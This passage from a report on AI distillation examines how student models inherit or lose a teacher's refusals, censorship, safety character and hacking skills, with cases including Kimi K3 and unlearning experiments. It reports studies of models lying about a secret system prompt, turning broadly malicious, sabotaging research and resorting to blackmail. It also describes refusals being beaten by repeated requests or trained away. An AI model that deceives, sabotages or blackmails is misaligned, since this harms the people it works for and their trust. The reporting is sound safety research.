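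Hidden instructions complicate this, because the student sees only the request and the answer. Marks and colleagues discuss a model that has to keep its system prompt secret. The model can claim not to know the prompt, or it can say that it can't reveal it. Both answers protect the secret, but the theory predicts that training on the false one will make an assistant more willing to lie. A teacher that denies having received a safety reminder could similarly teach its students dishonesty along with caution.

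The theory can account for a range of results, including the models that became broadly malicious after training on insecure code. It also helps explain why inoculation prompting works, since writing bad code on request is weak evidence of a character's motives. A study of GPT-4o's internals provides some further evidence, because a feature that controlled this kind of misbehaviour was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters. But Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the theory is. It is also easy to think of a character that fits a known result, so predictions made in advance would be better evidence.

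When Kutasov and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4 in a scenario that tempted it to sabotage research, it behaved better if the AI in the story was called Claude than if it had another name. Its safety training seems partly tied to the Claude character. Replacing "Claude" with the student's own name throughout a dataset might make the safe behaviour depend less on the name Claude, because the student would learn that behaviour under the name it will use.

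Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* applies the theory to models trained on earlier models' outputs, and argues that this training teaches the new model to be the same kind of entity as the earlier one. It predicts that developers will be able to change narrow, easily noticed behaviours with new training data, but that broad attitudes could be harder to change. If so, a developer could remove a copied refusal more easily than a copied outlook. Nobody seems to have tested this on students of commercial models.

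### Training with reasons

Experiments in which developers deliberately teach reasons give some idea of what an ordinary collector misses. Kutasov and colleagues reduced Claude Sonnet 4's misbehaviour by training it on conversations in which Claude advises people facing ethical dilemmas. Claude drafted each response, then rewrote it after rereading the relevant part of its constitution. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, compared with about 1% for the full method. The topics were the same, so most of the difference came from the quality of the answers. The rewriting may have improved the advice as well as the explanation, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

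Training directly on the right action generalized less widely. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like those in Anthropic's blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on those scenarios. The two models differ in other ways, but Anthropic saw the same pattern in its experiments on Sonnet 4.

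A collector who buys answers about code and spreadsheets will get few explanations of this quality. Explanations may also not be enough without examples. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) studied a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model trains on documents about how it should behave. The documents helped when the model also trained on examples, but were less effective when the training data contained no examples of the behaviour they described. A student may have a similar problem if it trains on saved traces that include a teacher's thoughts about safety but from which the collector has removed every refusal.

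Kutasov and colleagues found that the safety gains from training on better answers and on documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning, and the models kept getting safer. But Anthropic's reinforcement learning includes tasks that reward harmless behaviour. A competitor that trained its student only on coding tasks would not reward such behaviour, and the erosion in the Gemma and Qwen students suggests that the student could lose some of its caution.

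## What blocked and rerouted requests leave out of a student

When a provider blocks a request before the teacher answers, the collector gets only an error message, so the saved file contains neither the dangerous skill nor the teacher's refusal to use it. If a classifier cuts an answer off partway, the collector gets a fragment and will probably discard it. If the provider reroutes the request, the collector gets a full answer, but from another model, as when Opus 4.8 answered for Fable 5.

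The loss from the earlier derivation shows how these cases differ. Let *b*(*x*) be the fraction of times that the service blocks request *x*. A collector who sends *x* 100 times saves about 100 · (1 − *b*(*x*)) answers, so *x* counts for that much less in training. If *b*(*x*) is 1, the loss doesn't depend on how the student answers *x*, which then comes down to its earlier training and whatever it picks up from other requests. If the service reroutes *x* instead, the number of answers stays the same but the student's target becomes a mixture of two models:

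(1 − *b*(*x*)) · P_teacher(*y* | *x*) + *b*(*x*) · P_other(*y* | *x*).

Suppose a collector sends 500 advanced security questions and the classifier catches 95% of them. If those requests are blocked, the collector gets only 25 answers, probably to the mildest questions, since the classifier missed those. If they are rerouted, the collector gets all 500 answers, but the other model wrote 475 of them. The student will mostly learn that model's level of skill, along with its refusals if the collector keeps them in the training data.

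### Kimi K3's security tests

In July 2026, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published tests of its hacking ability. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies mainly on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. A model earns credit for how far it gets towards a working attack on each flaw. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The two bodies also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

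The table gives the results, with the exact ExploitBench scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Arbitrary code execution | Average step reached in the network attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US models | 76.2% | 20 of 41 tasks | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 0 of 41 tasks | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 0 of 41 tasks | 11 |

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, on a simulated network with no active defenders.

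The zero is unlikely to be bad luck. If the tasks were independent, a model that achieved code execution on 10% of such tasks would have about a 1% chance of failing all 41. But all the flaws are in the same piece of software, so the result may not carry over to other targets.

### Did Anthropic's classifiers cause the gap?

The Decoder suggests that K3 may have learned mostly from Claude's answers on general knowledge, programming and agent tasks. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so K3's training data would contain few answers to them. K3 could match leading models on ordinary benchmarks without learning their advanced hacking skills.

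The pattern of scores fits, since K3 came close to the best Western models on popular benchmarks. The institutes also turned off the US models' safeguards for the test, so Moonshot would have struggled to collect the same answers from the public services. Even with those answers, K3 might not have done much better.

K3's willingness to help is also consistent with this explanation, because a blocked request gives the student no refusal to copy. But other open models behave similarly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published earlier in July, reports that safeguards barely interfered with its tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but repeating the request a few times overcame the refusals.

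The same analysis suggests a simpler explanation for K3's low score. AISI estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, so K3, released in July, would be expected to match a closed model from between December and March. In April, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. An open model on the usual schedule would have been far behind them in July anyway. This doesn't completely rule out missing data, because AISI based its estimate on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose developers Anthropic also accuses of copying Claude.

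GLM-5.2's lower score doesn't settle the question either. The score could be low because GLM-5.2 missed the same blocked answers, or because it is an older and weaker model. A useful comparison would need an equally capable open model that had never trained on Claude's answers.

K3 was also far behind in mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. None of the Fable safeguards described earlier covers mathematics, so K3 may just be weaker on the hardest problems of any kind.

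The missing-data explanation also depends on which model taught K3. The deployment label that K3 sometimes produced belongs to Claude Opus 4.5. On the simulated network attack, AISI found that GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, and K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2. K3 therefore did better than Opus 4.5 on this test, so if Opus 4.5 was its main teacher, unblocking the teacher's answers might not have helped much. The explanation works better for a stronger teacher such as Fable 5, which US agencies say Moonshot used. Some researchers doubted in July that there was good evidence for that claim, and Claude's classifiers can explain less if K3 learned less from Claude.

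The evaluation has limits. UK AISI and CAISI called their results preliminary and estimated K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. They did not name the US models behind the 76.2% average (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*), so readers can't check how K3's alleged teacher scored. In its own earlier study, AISI thought its setup probably underestimated open models slightly. It also couldn't tell whether a model that stalled in a simulated attack lacked security skills or just struggled with long tasks.

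### Removing the data on purpose

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a more direct test of what missing data does. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with substantially more post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning). Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training text and the reinforcement-learning tasks but kept general coding, AsiaOne reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company wanted to avoid releasing an open model that would push the limits of cyber ability.

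In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) reports that a version trained without removing the data solved 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released model solved 81% and the original K3 solved 33.3%. Removing the data doubled the share of failed tasks, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about 83% of the unfiltered version's improvement over K3.

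So missing data can weaken a skill, as The Decoder's explanation assumes, but the effect here was small compared with the 44-point gap on ExploitBench. The two tests use different tasks, so the sizes are only roughly comparable. K3.1 Pro also started from K3, which had presumably seen plenty of security material, and a model that had never seen any might have lost much more.

The rise from 33.3% to 90.5% is harder to reconcile with the idea that blocked answers were holding K3 back. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's account, which attributes the skill to security content in the general training text and security tasks mixed into reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a teacher's answers to imitate, so K3 may have been weak in July mainly because Moonshot had not yet done enough of it. But Moonshot has not published the data, and some of it could have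 come from other models.

An independent test supports the claim that K3.1 Pro is much stronger. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Mythos 5 is the less restricted version of Fable 5, so K3.1 Pro has roughly the ability that Fable's classifiers were meant to keep from the public. Moonshot reached that level in October, about four months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, even though it trained K3.1 Pro on less security data than it could have used.

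### Censorship that a finance student didn't learn

Researchers can also study omission through political censorship, which is easy to detect in a student. CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach finance to a student built on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. It then asked both models 152 pairs of questions, each matching a topic sensitive in China, such as the Great Leap Forward, with a similar topic elsewhere, such as the Holodomor. Comparing the answers within each pair shows whether a model avoids Chinese topics in particular or painful history in general.

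In *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, by CTGT's founder, cgorlla, four AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores agreed closely with human scores on a sample. On the main political questions, the teacher's scores differed by 45 points between Chinese and non-Chinese topics. Every student's gap was within one point of the gap in the model it started from, so the study found no significant transfer of censorship.

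Readers objected that the finance data contained nothing about sensitive Chinese topics. One compared it to training a model on forestry and being surprised that it hadn't learned censorship. cgorlla replied that the company had expected this result but wanted evidence, because customers worry that a finance model with a Chinese teacher might pick up political bias. The amount of training was also small, and one critic quoted a figure of 220 prompts from CTGT's write-up.

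The result is useful for a company in that position, but it doesn't show that distillation removes censorship, because GPT-OSS never had DeepSeek's censorship. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* implies that distillation does remove it, and argues that other guardrails must be just as easy to remove. The article does mention that the study covered only one pairing of models and didn't test general safety rules.

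*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) examines students trained on data that includes some censored answers from DeepSeek's older model R1. The paper collects 10,030 questions that R1 censored but other models treated as harmless. R1 usually censored them by skipping its reasoning and giving a stock official statement. DeepSeek's own six students of R1 censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of these questions. Even after a large amount of distillation, a student can therefore fail to pick up its teacher's restriction if the data rarely shows it.

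The team then fine-tuned a Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 10 of these answers, the student gave censored responses to 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it did so for 95.5%. When the researchers replaced the 10 answers with one fixed refusal sentence, the rate was 98.5%. Qwen may have been easy to train to do this, since some newer Qwen models give the official position on Taiwan by default. Scores on maths and science tests barely fell, but the censorship spread to other sensitive topics.

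To keep a student from learning a refusal, someone collecting training data has to remove nearly every example of it. A refusal is one short pattern, so a classifier that blocks most dangerous requests could still let through enough examples for the student to learn it. Ten examples are much less likely to teach a complex skill with many parts, such as finding software flaws.

Deleting the examples may not be enough to keep a behavior out of the student when teacher and student share starting weights. Konig and colleagues trained students on harmless answers alone, and the students lost some of their refusals. CTGT's teacher and student came from different companies, so its result doesn't contradict this. CTGT plans to try a Qwen student next.

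### Fresh students of a suppressed teacher

Omission can also be deliberate. Unlearning means training a model to lose a particular skill, but the usual methods mostly hide the skill, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked whether a new student of such a model would also have the hidden skill.

The first experiment tested an ideal case. One small model learned English and Korean, and another learned only English. The bilingual model was then trained to match the English-only model's output probabilities, on both Korean and English text, until the two behaved almost identically. A student with random starting weights was trained to match the same outputs. When all three models were then fine-tuned on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the student learned it about as slowly as the English-only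 model.

Next, they replaced the English-only teacher with a bilingual model whose Korean they had suppressed using standard unlearning methods. Fresh students of this teacher relearned Korean much more slowly than the teacher did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained from scratch without Korean. The same approach worked for multiplication and division, though less well when the unlearning method had left more of the skill in place.

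Training a fresh student is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the suppressed model's weights and repairing them by distillation. The starting point was

θ_start = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + αβ*N*,

where *N* is random noise, β sets its size, and α controls how far the weights move from the old model. Larger values of α made the skill harder to recover but needed more training to repair the model. At its strongest, the method was about as robust as retraining without the unwanted data, for 60% to 80% of the computing cost. On a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, it made hazardous knowledge harder to recover but also lowered a general knowledge score by almost 5%.

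These students had the teacher's full probabilities, and the most robust ones started with random weights. Someone who buys saved answers gets only text and usually starts from a model pretrained on a lot of material about computer security. Such a student is more like the bilingual model. It can copy a teacher that never shows the skill and still keep what it learned before, and a little fine-tuning may make the skill reappear. A provider that blocks dangerous answers can stop its own model from teaching the skill to a student, but it can't remove what the student has learned from other training.

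### Why a missing skill differs from a learned refusal

A model that has learned to refuse a task may still be able to do it. A clever prompt can sometimes get the answer out, and anyone who has the weights can train the refusal away, which AISI says is often easy. Neither method works if the model lacks the skill, because someone would first have to teach it. How much training that takes is a better measure of safety than whether the model refuses, so Lee and colleagues measured relearning speed.

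Removing a model's refusals is a simple way to test whether it lacks an ability or only refuses to use it. A commenter on cgorlla's post described doing this with explicit fiction. Some models then wrote it competently, while others produced nonsense and had clearly never been trained on any. Tests that leave refusals in place can confuse refusal with inability, which is why the institutes switched off the US models' safeguards before comparing them with K3.

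A refusal can depend on the request, so a model can decline to attack somebody's network and still help a company find flaws in its own old software. A model without the skill can't help the attacker or the company. Moonshot cited defenders' needs as a reason for releasing K3.1 Pro openly, and removing more security data would have made the model less useful to them.

Blocking requests to the teacher can produce a student with neither the skill to fulfill them nor the tendency to refuse them. That student is fairly safe while it lacks the skill, but its developer can train the skill in later, and nothing copied from the teacher will then make the student refuse to use it. If the developer wants refusals, it has to train them in separately.
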